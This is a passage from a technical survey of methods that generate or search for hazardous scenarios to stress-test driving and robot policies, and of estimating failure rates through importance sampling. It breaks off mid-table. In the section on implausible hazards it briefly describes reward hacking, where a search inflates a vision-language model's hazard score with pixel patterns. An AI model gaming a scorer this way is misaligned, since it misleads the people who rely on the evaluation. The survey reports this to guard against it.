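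CCFM makes the collision a condition that the trajectory has to meet. A program first chooses a nearby vehicle and one of four collision types (rear-end, side, cut-in or head-on), based on the vehicle's distance from the ego vehicle, its relative position and the lanes the two are in. The condition then specifies the point of contact, the angle between the vehicles and the severity of the impact at a target time.

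The generator uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that turns noise into a trajectory in small steps. After each step, an algorithm looks for the nearest sequence of accelerations and turns that would meet the condition. It then mixes this sequence with the original noise, using less noise each time, so early steps stay close to what the model learned from real traffic and the last step is meant to satisfy the condition exactly.

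CCFM produced a collision in 46.4% of scenes. Many scenes ended safely because the ego vehicle keeps reacting while the other vehicle approaches, and because some road layouts rule out the planned collision. The collision rate was higher against a simple car-following policy (51.6%) than against a planner with explicit collision avoidance (36.1%). Li and colleagues did not separate collisions that a better policy could have avoided from unavoidable ones, so a crash in this test doesn't necessarily indicate a fault in the policy.

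When the program could choose the collision type for each scene, 84% of the resulting collisions were of the chosen type. Requesting the same type in every scene gave much poorer results.

| Type requested in every scene | Scenes with a collision | Collisions of the requested type |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 30% | 71% |
| Head-on | 28% | 16% |
| Side | 31% | 15% |
| Cut-in | 40% | 5% |

Requests for a cut-in produced many collisions, but nearly all were of another type. The 84% therefore depends partly on choosing a collision type that suits the scene. *CrashDiffuser* (2026) similarly takes requests for contact with the front, rear or side of the target vehicle. It generates several short trajectories, carries out the one that best fits the request and then plans again.

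### Searching for the right starting noise

A video model outputs only pixels, so another network has to interpret the clip and score the hazard. *StressDream* uses such a score to steer video world models by changing the random noise from which denoising starts, while leaving the model and the denoising passes unchanged.

This works because some samplers add no further noise along the way. With such a sampler, the opening images, the planned actions and the starting noise fully determine the clip, so choosing the noise means choosing one of the model's possible futures. For the driving model Vista, the noise consists of 921,600 numbers. The search repeats four steps:

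1. The world model generates a clip from the current noise.
2. A vision-language model receives the clip and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the ego vehicle collides with another vehicle. The hazard score is log P(yes) − log P(no), so it is 0 when the two answers are equally likely and about 2.2 when "yes" has a probability of 90%.
3. A program calculates how the clip would have to change to raise the score, and uses a scaled version of this gradient as the direction in which to change the noise.
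4. It adds a correction that keeps the noise typical of random noise, and takes a small step.

The researchers ran 20 rounds per clip for driving and 10 for robots, and kept the highest-scoring clip. A driving search took about 30 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, compared with one or two minutes for an ordinary clip.

The third step is a shortcut, because computing the exact gradient means tracing the effect of the noise through all 50 denoising passes, which needs too much memory for Vista. The team could compare both methods on Ctrl-World, a smaller robot model. Only the shortcut raised the score there, perhaps because the exact gradient suffered from rounding errors over so many passes.

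Without the correction in the fourth step, the search drifts towards noise that random sampling would never produce, which the model turns into implausible video. If a sampler draws D independent numbers from a standard bell curve, the length of the resulting vector (the square root of the sum of their squares) is almost always close to √D. For Vista, √D is 960, and the length has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. An array of zeros has the highest probability density, but its length is 0, so no sampler would draw it. The correction pulls the length back towards 960. It also penalises excess energy at particular spatial frequencies and correlations between the numbers, because random noise has neither.

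A noise array can pass these checks and still produce a rare event. Suppose one in a million random arrays leads to a collision. That array has about the same length as the other 999,999 and is just as free of patterns, so the correction would not reject it.

### A car with known dynamics

Nobody knows which futures are possible on a real street, so the researchers first tested the method on a simulated car whose behaviour they had programmed. The car moves at 1 metre per second, and at each 0.05-second time step it has a 20% chance of turning in the opposite direction to the one commanded. It fails if it enters a circle with a radius of 25 centimetres at the centre of the area. The team trained a small world model on images from 4,000 random drives, then tested it on 5,000 new combinations of starting position and steering commands. To find out whether a failure was possible, they ran the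 original simulation 10,000 times for each combination.

StressDream found most of the possible failures and raised few false alarms, while ten random rollouts often missed possible failures. Guidance during the denoising passes and noise optimisation without the correction both produced many failures that the true car could not have. The generated images' average distance from the training data was 167 for ordinary sampling, 172 for StressDream, 194 for guided denoising and 697 for noise optimisation without any of the corrections.

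The test treats a combination as dangerous if even one of the 10,000 true simulations entered the circle. A 50% risk and a 1 in 10,000 risk therefore both count as possible failures, and a steered rollout that finds a failure doesn't show how likely it is.

### Robot failures and missing collisions

For the robot tests, the team fine-tuned Ctrl-World on 100 to 250 remotely controlled attempts, including failures, at each of six tasks, such as stacking blocks and pouring coffee beans. They then gave the model the opening images and actions from 100 real failures. Recall, the share of these failures that also appeared in the generated video, rose from 54% with unsteered sampling to 94% with StressDream.

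As with the dashcam crashes, a high score on real failures isn't enough to show that the method works. StressDream also predicted failure for some but not all of the attempts that had succeeded. Some of these predictions may be false alarms, but a robot can also succeed by luck, for example when it handles an open bag carelessly and nothing spills.

Another experiment supports the second explanation for at least some cases. The team fine-tuned a robot policy on 40 successful demonstrations per task, giving a tenth of the usual weight to any demonstration that steering could turn into a failure. On every task, this policy succeeded more often on the real robot than one fine-tuned with equal weights. If those demonstrations had been no riskier than the rest, reducing their weight should not have helped.

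The most informative result for crash testing is a failed attempt to steer a model towards collisions. The researchers tested the released version of Vista, which had not been trained on collisions, and a version they had fine-tuned on driving videos that included them. Even with steering, clips from the released model matched the request less well than random clips from the fine-tuned one. Steering can find a rare event only if the model has learned to generate it.

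But a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. StressDream makes only local changes to the noise. Two random noise arrays for Vista are typically about 1,360 units apart, and the search moved the noise by far less than that, so it may miss collisions elsewhere in the noise space. In this experiment, the comparison with the fine-tuned model makes missing training data the most likely explanation for the failure. A tester who fails to steer a model into a crash needs a similar comparison. If the same method also fails on scenes that really ended in a crash, its failure on the test scene is little evidence that the policy is safe.

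### Requesting a percentile of risk

StressDream produces the most hazardous clip it can find, but a tester may want a chosen level of difficulty. A fixed threshold doesn't provide this, because what counts as dangerous depends on the traffic. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How corner is a corner case?*, measured risk on highways by the smallest post-encroachment time between the ego vehicle and any vehicle around it. This time gap was one second or less in 32% of futures in recordings with three to five vehicles and 61% in those with nine or more, so a gap that is fairly risky in light traffic is ordinary in dense traffic.

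Their system takes a percentile p as its request and converts it into a target gap for the situation at hand. Let F(y) be the share of natural futures, given the last second of traffic, in which the smallest gap is y seconds or less. The target is

q(p) = F⁻¹(1 − p)

For the 90th percentile, the target is the gap that only a tenth of natural futures match or fall below. It might be 0.4 seconds in one scene and 1.2 seconds in another.

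The researchers had to estimate F, because each recorded situation has only one future. They trained a network on 9,913 recordings to predict the distribution of gaps from the recent motion of the vehicles. For every possible threshold, the loss compares the predicted probability of a gap below it with whether such a gap occurred. The researchers then used a separate set of recordings to adjust the predicted probabilities.

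A diffusion model then generates seven seconds of traffic, with the percentile and the target gap among its inputs. During the last 15 of 50 denoising passes, a program measures the smallest gap in the unfinished trajectories and moves the vehicles until that gap is close to the target. Each adjustment moves them by at most half a metre.

The team requested the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles in each of 96 situations, with three different noise samples, for a total of 1,440 requests. The system met 1,422 of them to within five percentile points. The next table shows how much of this accuracy came from guidance.

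| Use of the request | Requests met |
|---|---|
| Input to the network and guidance | 98.8% |
| Guidance only | 95.1% |
| Input to the network only | 24.8% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

Requesting a specific output from the network had little effect on its own. Selecting from random samples also worked poorly. Even when another traffic model generated 15 samples per situation, the closest sample came within five points of the request only 34% of the time.

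### Errors in the reference distribution

The success rate of 98.8% measures how well the generator hits its target on the estimated scale. It doesn't show that the scale is right. If the network overestimates how often vehicles pass closely in some situation, a future that it places at the 80th percentile may really belong at the 90th, and the generator will still have met the request. Liu and colleagues express this as a bound:

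true percentile error ≤ measured percentile error + ε

where ε (epsilon) is the largest difference between the estimated and true values of F in that situation. The measured error averaged less than one percentile point, but nobody can measure ε for a single situation that never recurs. The researchers could check only whether the predicted probabilities were right across thousands of recordings. In the part of the scale that matters most for requests from the 70th to the 95th percentile, the largest discrepancy was about one percentage point. On the low-risk side it reached eight points. Individual situations may have larger errors that cancel in the pooled result.

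An error of one point is harmless at the 90th percentile but would make more extreme requests almost meaningless.

| Requested percentile | Intended frequency | Actual frequency if F is off by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | 1 in 10 | between 1 in 11 and 1 in 9 |
| 99th | 1 in 100 | between never and 1 in 50 |
| 99.9th | 1 in 1,000 | between never and 1 in 91 |

The study made no requests above the 90th percentile. If one rollout in six million contains a crash, as in the earlier estimate for average American driving, the crash lies around the 99.99998th percentile. A network trained on 9,913 futures has no data for placing an event that far out.

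The scale also depends on which recordings the researchers used. They kept only those in which every vehicle stayed in view for the full seven seconds, which excluded more than four fifths of the candidates. A percentile therefore ranks a future only against others in which every vehicle stayed in view, and the excluded futures may have been riskier or safer.

### Implausible and repeated hazards

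All these methods reward a generator for producing the requested event, so it can score well by producing the event unrealistically. In one StressDream example, the requested event was a shrinking distance to the vehicle ahead. Without the noise correction, that vehicle slid backwards and lost its shape, whereas with the correction it stayed in place while the ego vehicle approached. The correction reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them, and video quality still fell slightly in the later rounds of the search.

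The search can also raise the hazard score without meaningfully changing the video, by finding a pattern of pixels that makes the vision-language model output "yes". Researchers call this reward hacking. StressDream therefore used other models and human raters to judge the finished clips. Testers need the same precaution, because the network that steered a clip is the most likely to misjudge it.

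Even a clip that every judge accepts is plausible only under the world model. If the model exaggerates how abruptly pedestrians change direction, steering will readily produce a pedestrian who leaps in front of the car, and the correction will not account for the exaggeration.

Steering can also produce the same few hazards repeatedly. A search that follows the gradient of a hazard score tends to find whatever raises the score most easily from where it starts. On the street with the parked van, it might produce a hundred clips of an adult stepping out at the van's bumper and none of a cyclist swerving around an open door, so the clips would test the policy on little more than one hazard.

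The comparison by Li and colleagues suggests that the mix of collision types depends strongly on the method. In SAFE-SIM's collisions, 61% of the contacts were on the side of the ego vehicle and 10% were at the rear, compared with 35% and 51% in CCFM's. Both systems used the same recorded scenes and driving policy, so neither mix can be used to estimate which crashes are common in real traffic.

In *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, Kim and Choi (2026) argue that altering the paths of vehicles already in a scene limits the variety of crashes. Their method inserts a new vehicle at the moment of impact, in contact with the ego vehicle, and a learned traffic model then generates its path backwards in time. The method can therefore produce crashes with vehicles that were not in the recording, but it doesn't make them occur in realistic proportions,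 because it places each collision before generating the path that leads to it.

### Why a steered hazard has no frequency

A successful search shows that a hazard is possible under the model, but not how likely it is. Suppose that, without steering, one model gives a pedestrian stepping out a probability of 1 in 100 and another gives it 1 in 10 million. Steering might produce a convincing clip of the event from both models, and the clips would not reveal which model gave it the higher probability.

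StressDream also reversed the sign of the hazard score for the simulated car, and the same method then found futures in which the car stayed unusually far from the circle. A tester could make either kind of rollout the majority by changing the request, so the share of steered rollouts that end badly depends on the request and the strength of the search.

Percentile requests come closer to giving a frequency, because each fifth of the scale contains a fifth of natural futures. Liu and colleagues suggest that results from evenly spaced percentiles could be combined to estimate how often a policy fails in natural traffic, if the generated futures resemble natural ones at each level of risk.

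Their test of a simple driving program shows how much the estimate depends on that condition. The program replaced the ego vehicle in 288 scenarios at each of the five percentiles. Other vehicles hit it from behind in 0, 2, 3 and 4 scenarios at the four lower percentiles, and in 42 at the 90th. If each level stands for a fifth of natural traffic, the combined estimate is 51 collisions in 1,440 scenarios, or 3.5% of seven-second stretches of highway driving. On average, a vehicle in the United States has a police-reported crash in about one of every 2.5 million such stretches.

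The researchers don't present these collisions as a real crash rate. The surrounding vehicles followed their generated paths without reacting, so when the program drove more slowly than the original ego vehicle, the vehicle behind ran into it. Almost every generated future had the requested gap, but only if the ego vehicle also followed its generated path.

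## Searching for scenarios that make a given policy fail

A tester who steers every rollout towards the same hazard may miss a policy's particular weakness. A policy that brakes well for pedestrians behind parked vans may still crash when another car cuts in. To find such weaknesses, the tester can run the policy as part of the search and keep changing the scenario until the policy crashes.

### The likeliest failure

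If the search can change anything, it can make almost any policy crash, because an oncoming car can always swerve into its lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. They call everything that varies by chance a disturbance, such as the wind or the movements of other road users. At each time step, a search program chooses a disturbance x and receives a reward:

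- log p(x | s) for each step, where s is the current state of the simulation
- a fixed bonus R_E if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends safely, where d is the miss distance

The miss distance lets the program rank safe runs by how close they came to failure. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the failure with the highest total reward is also the most probable.

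Suppose a car passes the parked van in three time steps, ordinary behaviour has a probability of 0.9 per step, and the bonus is 100.

| Path | Probability of each step | Sum of logs | End of run | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits twice, then sprints out; crash | 0.9, 0.9, 0.00001 | −11.7 | +100 | 88.3 |
| Pedestrian walks out, camera misses them twice; crash | 0.01, 0.1, 0.1 | −9.2 | +100 | 90.8 |
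| Pedestrian stays 3 metres away; no crash | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.3 | −3 | −3.3 |

The program gives a higher score to the crash with the walking pedestrian because it is about 12 times as probable as the crash with the sprinting one. The bonus must be large enough to raise a crash's score above that of the safe run. If it were zero, both crashes would score lower than the safe run, and the program would stop searching for crashes.

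The most likely failure path may not belong to the most likely kind of failure. If the pedestrian could sprint out in 100 slightly different ways, each as improbable as the one in the table, sprinting would cause about eight times as many crashes as the single path in which the pedestrian walks, but the search would still return the walking path.

Lee and colleagues choose disturbances by setting the simulator's random seeds, so their method doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. The method, a version of Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of seeds. It returns more often to branches with high rewards, but gives a bonus to seeds it has rarely tried. Repeating the same seeds replays the failure exactly. The simulator must still report the probability of each step. Many trajectory models can do this, but it is much harder for a video diffusion model.

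### Near misses between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and instructs them to climb or descend. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18, with the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A separate comparison gave the search and ordinary random sampling equal computing time. The search found more near collisions as that time increased, while random sampling found none.

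The 18% is the search's success rate, not the risk of a near collision. Random simulation of about six million encounters from the same statistical model put the risk for a later prototype at about 1 in 5,700. Other methods, such as dense reinforcement learning, are designed to find crashes faster while giving an unbiased estimate of their probability.

The search was useful because the failures it found showed how the system could go wrong. In some encounters between three aircraft, for example, each received conflicting messages from the other two. The system then told all three to climb at the same rate, so they drew closer horizontally without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem.

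Other failures were less informative, including some in which a pilot suddenly flew towards the other aircraft just before they passed. Lee and colleagues consider this even rarer than in their model, because the simulator left out the effect of an earlier alert that real pilots receive about nearby traffic. The log-probability term can only make failures as realistic as the model of the disturbances.

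The researchers also adapted the reward to compare two systems. The program gains reward by making one system fail and loses reward if the other fails too. In 10 of the 2,700 starting encounters, it found cases where ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, succeeded. It found the reverse in 22. A developer could use the same method to check whether a new driving policy has weaknesses that the old one lacked.

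The most likely failure found also depends on the search method. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the approach to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, produced more probable failures than tree search did. A tester who had used only tree search would therefore have underestimated the probability of the most likely crash.

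### Searching a learned traffic model

Adaptive stress testing needs a model of how other road users behave. Rempe, Philion and colleagues learned one from nuScenes recordings in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021). Their system, STRIVE, represents each vehicle's future by a latent vector, a short list of numbers that a decoder network turns into a path. Another network estimates how probable each latent vector is, given the map and the last two seconds of traffic.

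STRIVE starts from a recorded scene and repeatedly adjusts the latent vectors. In each round, it decodes them into six seconds of traffic, runs the policy in that traffic, and computes a loss that falls as another vehicle gets closer to the ego vehicle. The loss rises when the latent vectors become improbable or move far from the recorded scene, and when other vehicles hit each other or leave the road. The policy can be a black box because the traffic model contains an imitation of it, which the search keeps fitting to the policy's actual path.

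The penalty for improbable behaviour is weakest for the vehicle most likely to cause the crash. Its weight for vehicle i is

γᵢ = 1 − Σₜ δᵢ,ₜ

where the δ values add up to 1 across all vehicles and moments, and are largest where a vehicle is closest to the ego vehicle. The vehicle about to collide therefore has a γ near zero. Rempe and colleagues made this exception because the training data contain no collisions, so a strong penalty made it hard to produce any. A simple model of steering and acceleration still keeps the vehicle's motion physically possible, but little prevents its driver from doing something no real driver would do.

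The search made a simple rule-based policy crash in 27.4% of scenes, up from 1.2% before it changed them. The researchers also tried changing one vehicle's accelerations directly, without the learned traffic model, and tested this on a policy that replayed the recorded driving. In scenes where both methods caused a crash, the attacking vehicle's average acceleration was 2.0 metres per second squared without the traffic model and 0.98 with it.

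### Removing unavoidable crashes

A crash reveals little about a policy if no policy could have avoided it, as when several cars box in the ego vehicle. STRIVE therefore searches again after each crash, keeping the other vehicles on their paths and looking for a path that would have taken the ego vehicle to safety. If it finds none, it discards the scenario. For the rule-based policy, it found a safe path in 86.8% of the crashes. Crashes from behind were the most likely to have no safe path, since they are often the following driver's fault.

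Without this filter, a developer might tune the policy to prevent unavoidable crashes, for example by making it brake for every car that could swerve. But the filter can also remove useful crashes, because the search for a safe path may fail to find one that exists. The search also favours paths that are probable under the traffic model, and a violent swerve may be improbable because the recorded drivers rarely needed one.

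A crash can also look unavoidable only because the scenario starts too late. With the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier examples, a car travelling at 10 metres per second can't stop for a pedestrian who appears 8 metres ahead. At 6 metres per second, it would stop in 6 metres. If the scenario starts when the pedestrian appears, a filter of this kind discards the crash, even though the policy approached the van too fast.

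The filter can also make the opposite mistake. Because it uses every vehicle's future movements, it may find a safe path that requires the ego vehicle to react before there is any sign of danger. An estimate of tail risk should include unavoidable crashes in any case, because they injure people too.

Rempe and colleagues also used the crashes to tune the policy's settings. Adding them to the ordinary scenes used for tuning reduced the policy's collision rate on other generated crash scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it on ordinary scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%. When a network switched the policy to separate settings in dangerous situations, the rates were 4.6% on ordinary scenes and 54.3% on generated crash scenes. Many of the remaining crashes were head-on or from behind, where the policy needed to leave its lane, but no settings could make it change lanes.

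### Training on variations of risky scenes

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Engine*, start from failures in recorded driving and train the policy on variations of them. Their system has four steps:

1. The policy plans a path for each recorded scene, and a simple simulator checks whether that path hits anything or leaves the road. In about 50,000 scenes, this identified 5,340 risky ones.
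2. The system reconstructs each risky scene in three dimensions from the recorded camera and laser data. It represents the scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs, which it can render from new camera positions.
3. A diffusion model generates new traffic for the scene. It may shift the destinations of nearby vehicles by up to a metre, or send one of them to almost the same place as the ego vehicle.
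4. The policy drives in these scenes and learns from a reward for safety, progress and comfort. Hitting another road user reduces the reward to zero, and a separate penalty keeps the policy close to its original behaviour.

The researchers tested the resulting policy on 288 risky scenes from separate recordings. Each test lasted four seconds, and the policy succeeded if it neither crashed nor left the road.

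| Further training | Success | Progress score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary recorded scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Risky recorded scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of risky scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Interactive risky scenes without new traffic | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Full World Engine | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

The full system cut failures from about 76 to 32. Training on ordinary scenes didn't help, so more training alone can't explain the gain. The policy trained on synthetic replays succeeded almost as often as the full system but made much less progress, and a car can avoid many crashes by barely moving. Adding new traffic also raised success but reduced progress, so some of that gain may come from more cautious driving. The full system still improved both success and progress over the original policy.

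The gain was larger than the gain from doubling the original training data. The paper estimates that matching it with recorded driving alone would take roughly ten times as much data, while the project page by Li, Chen and colleagues gives a figure of 14 times. Both figures are extrapolated well beyond the largest dataset in the experiment.

### From generated hazards to real roads

The policy was tested on new scenes, but in the same simulator it had trained in. A policy can learn a simulator's peculiarities along with how to drive. The reconstructed images, for example, deteriorate when the car moves far from its recorded path, and the traffic model is less accurate for pedestrians and cyclists. A good score in the same simulator therefore doesn't show that the policy handles real hazards better.

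The team also took a policy for Huawei's commercial driver-assistance system, already trained on about 80,000 hours of driving, and trained it further on a mix of one million generated clips and five million ordinary ones. They then ran the policy on the car's own computer in an industrial test simulator. Collisions fell by 45.5% in 643 rare cut-in scenarios, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8% in rare interaction scenarios. In almost 11,000 common scenarios, collisions with moving road users fell by 13.2%, so the training did not improve rare cases at the expense of common ones.

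These results are better evidence than those from the academic benchmark, because they come from a stronger policy and a much larger set of tests. But they are still simulated, and a percentage doesn't show how many collisions there were. A fall from 11 collisions to 6 and a fall from 110 to 60 are both 45.5%, but the first could easily be chance.

On real roads in Shanghai, the retrained policy drove about 200 kilometres without an intervention by the safety driver, while the original policy needed one. This difference is very weak evidence, because if the policies were equally safe, a single intervention would be equally likely to happen to either. The safety driver intervened when another car began to merge into the lane and the original policy accelerated. The retrained policy slowed down smoothly in a similar situation, but the two cars faced different drivers at different moments. The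 team would need a far longer test to show that the training prevents real crashes.

### Confirming robot failures on hardware

Robot researchers can check some predicted failures by building the simulated scene on a real table. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of a robot's workspace. A video model generated the views from the other cameras, and the policy then acted in the resulting video.

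The team chose scenes in which the danger depends on how the robot carries out its task. A filter can reject an instruction to pour bleach over an electronic device without a rollout. Google's vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro selected scenes with a hazard and some ambiguity, such as one in which the robot is told to "pick up the bottle" and one of several bottles is unsafe.

In one generated rollout, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still inside, which could break the screen. The team rebuilt both scenes with real props and observed the same unsafe behaviour.

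These examples show that the video model can reveal real weaknesses, but the team didn't report how often the model's predictions were right. A tester would also want to know how many predicted failures didn't happen on the real robot and how many real failures the model missed. The model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere during contact, so some of its predictions are likely to be wrong.

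*RedVLA* (2026) repeated the physical test ten times per task with two robot policies that had succeeded more than 90% of the time on simple tasks, such as placing a cup on a bowl. When the researchers put a knife on the target object and cups in the robot's way, the policies behaved unsafely in more than 80% of trials, a rate that applies only to these staged scenes.

A single physical trial is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but it can show that a failure isn't an artefact of the simulator. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a real robot arm in five tasks, once each. One task was to wipe a bare computer memory module with a wet tissue. The paper presents the results as evidence that the risks are real, not as an estimate of how often they occur.

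### Failures of the simulator

A search that rewards crashes also rewards simulator errors that look like crashes. Suppose a policy really fails in 1 of 10,000 scenarios, and the simulator wrongly shows a failure in another 10. A tester who runs all 10,000 will see 11 failures, only one of them real. A search can return an even smaller share of real failures if the simulator's errors are easier to find than the policy's real failures.

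*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) combines a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one. In its emergency braking test, the policy has to detect a pedestrian from laser data in the detailed simulator, while the simple one gives it the pedestrian's exact position and models the car's motion more crudely. A search in the simple simulator may pursue false failures, which are crashes that don't happen in the detailed one, and it misses crashes that only the detailed one shows.

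The researchers ran a sample of scenarios in both a simple simulator and a detailed one, then trained a classifier to predict when the two would agree. Their search uses the simple simulator when the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence, and the detailed one otherwise. On average, it found 2.1 times as many failures that also occurred in the detailed simulator as a search using only that simulator, and it used 31% fewer detailed runs. But the detailed simulator can also be wrong, so these failures still need to be checked against reality.

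*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned world model as the fast simulator. The model generates several rollouts for each proposed test and predicts how likely the policy is to fail. The search then runs the most promising tests in an ordinary simulator. With the same number of these runs, DreamTest found 22% to 79% more new failures than the best competing method, depending on the task. A false alarm from the world model wastes one run, but if the model wrongly predicts success, the search skips the test and misses the failure.

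The same study also found false failures in earlier work, which had used failures recorded while the policy was still learning. When the researchers reran 4,547 parking tests with the finished policy, 71 former failures succeeded and 20 former successes failed, which lowered the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%. Retraining a policy can therefore make a list of its failure scenarios outdated.

### What a failed search means

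Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of the 100 aircraft encounters. They point out that, in each of these, either a near collision was impossible or the search failed to find one. A search of a large simulator generally can't prove that no failure exists. Formal verification sometimes can, but only within a mathematical model and usually only for simple systems.

The result depends first on what the search could change. The aircraft tests assumed perfect sensors, so they could not reveal a failure caused by sensor noise. STRIVE gives the policy the exact positions of other vehicles and contains no pedestrians or cyclists, so it can't show that a policy overlooks pedestrians. World Engine starts only from failures it finds in recorded driving, so its search won't find a kind of hazard that no recording contains.

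Even when the search space contains a failure, the search may run too few tests to find it. Suppose a policy fails only when the pedestrian's speed, starting time and distance from the van are each within a particular 1% of their range. The failures then occupy one millionth of the search space, and 2,000 random tests have only a 0.2% chance of finding one. A search guided by miss distance can do much better if that distance shrinks steadily as the test conditions approach those that cause the failure. Miss distance doesn't help if the policy brakes perfectly until one unusual coat makes its camera fail to detect the pedestrian, because the distance doesn't shrink before the failure appears.

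The simulator can also hide failures. If a video model makes a vehicle vanish before impact, as Vista did in some of the dashcam tests, the search may never find a crash, even with more computing time.

A tester can learn more from a search that finds no failures by first running the same search on a policy with a known weakness. Rempe and colleagues could do this because they knew their policy could not change lanes, and their search produced many crashes that exploited this limitation. As with failed steering, finding no failures means little if the search also misses the known weakness. Passing this check shows only that the search can find that kind of weakness.

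### Counting kinds of failure

Like steering, a search can keep finding the same weakness. In *Dynasto* (2026), researchers grouped about 200 distinct failures of a driving policy into about 12 patterns of similar failures. A genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the most successful scenarios, found slightly more patterns than random search, but the difference could have been due to chance.

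Other comparisons found larger differences between methods. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) ran three methods for 1,600 search steps each. Its own method found an average of 11 types of collision, MOSAT found 9 and AV-Fuzzer found 5. AV-Fuzzer soon stopped finding new types, so a tester using it alone might have concluded that there were no more to find. The tester couldn't check this with Good's formula for the total probability of unseen outcomes, because the formula assumes random sampling and a search is designed to return to scenarios that have already led to crashes.

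The number of failure types also depends on how finely the researchers divide them. Xu and colleagues therefore grouped failures into anywhere from 2 to 40 clusters and compared the methods at every setting. Their method covered the most clusters at almost every setting, so its advantage doesn't depend on one choice of categories.

A search can find varied failures and still miss the worst ones. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) tested a four-legged robot and counted a run as a failure if the robot's speed differed too much from the commanded speed. One search method, BAMS, found mostly failures just past the threshold and often missed severe ones. The paper's own method, which aims to cover different failures, found more at each level of severity, though the comparison used only two runs of 30 simulations each. In a driving test, a search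 with the same weakness as BAMS might find many light contacts at walking speed but miss the high-speed collisions that matter most for tail risk.

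## Importance sampling and splitting: from staged hazards back to probabilities

A search can find hundreds of crashes without showing how often any of them would happen in ordinary traffic. To estimate that frequency, a tester has to know how much more often the test produced each crash than normal sampling would have. The methods for doing this come from rare-event simulation, a branch of statistics also used in insurance, finance and reliability engineering.

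### The cost of plain sampling

Plain Monte Carlo sampling estimates the probability p of a dangerous event as the share of n independent rollouts in which it occurs. Each rollout counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so one rollout has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n rollouts has variance p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the typical error as a fraction of the true value:

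relative error = √((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

The expected number of dangerous rollouts is np, so the accuracy of the estimate of p depends on how many dangerous rollouts the tester sees. An error of 10% requires about 100. If p is 0.000001, that takes 100 million rollouts, whereas 3 million would usually be enough to see the event once. At one minute per clip, which is fast for a model like Vista, a single graphics processor would need 190 years to generate 100 million clips.

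### Reweighting altered samples

Importance sampling draws rollouts from a proposal distribution, in which hazards are more common than normal, and then corrects for the change. Let p₀(x) be the normal probability of a rollout x, q(x) its probability under the proposal, and I(x) a marker that is 1 if the rollout is dangerous and 0 if not. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing, so

p = Σ I(x) p₀(x) = Σ I(x) × [p₀(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

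where the sums run over all possible rollouts (for continuous quantities they become integrals). The last expression is an average over rollouts drawn from q. The tester can therefore sample from q, give each dangerous rollout the importance weight w(x) = p₀(x)/q(x), and divide the total by the number of rollouts.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind the van in 1 of 1,000 normal rollouts, and the policy hits 2% of these pedestrians. If the proposal makes the pedestrian step out half the time, 1,000 rollouts will contain about 500 pedestrians and 10 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated collision rate is 10 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 50,000, which matches the true rate of 0.001 × 0.02. Plain sampling would need 50,000 rollouts to produce one collision on average.

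The identity holds only if q can produce every dangerous rollout that p₀ can. It also recovers the probability under p₀, which is the simulator's distribution rather than that of real traffic. If the simulator makes pedestrians step out half as often as they really do, importance sampling will converge to the wrong probability, though with fewer rollouts than direct sampling.

The best possible proposal contains only dangerous rollouts, in their normal proportions:

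q*(x) = I(x) p₀(x) / p

Every rollout drawn from q* has weight p, so a single one would give the exact answer. But the formula for q* contains p, the number the tester is trying to estimate. In practice, testers look for a proposal close to q* that they can sample from.

### A threshold of four standard deviations

Suppose the car crashes or not depending on a single random disturbance Z, such as the error in its estimate of the distance to the pedestrian. Z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the car crashes if Z is 4 or more. The true crash probability is 0.0000317, or about 1 in 31,600. A plain sample of 1,000 draws contains no crash 97% of the time. When it does contain a crash, the estimated probability is at least 0.001, which is about 32 times the true probability.

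Now let the proposal be the same bell curve centred on 4. The weight of a draw z is

w(z) = e^(−z²/2) / e^(−(z−4)²/2) = e^(8−4z)

The table works through six illustrative draws.

| Draw z | Crash | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | No | 0.0273 | 0 |
| 3.5 | No | 0.00248 | 0 |
| 3.8 | No | 0.000747 | 0 |
| 4.2 | Yes | 0.000151 | 0.000151 |
| 4.6 | Yes | 0.0000304 | 0.0000304 |
| 5.3 | Yes | 0.00000185 | 0.00000185 |

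The contributions average 0.0000305, within 4% of the true value. Being this close is luck, since the typical error with six draws is 87%. Reducing that error to 10% takes about 450 draws, compared with 3.2 million under plain sampling.

Moving the proposal further produces more crashes but a worse estimate.

| Centre of the proposal | Draws that crash | Draws needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
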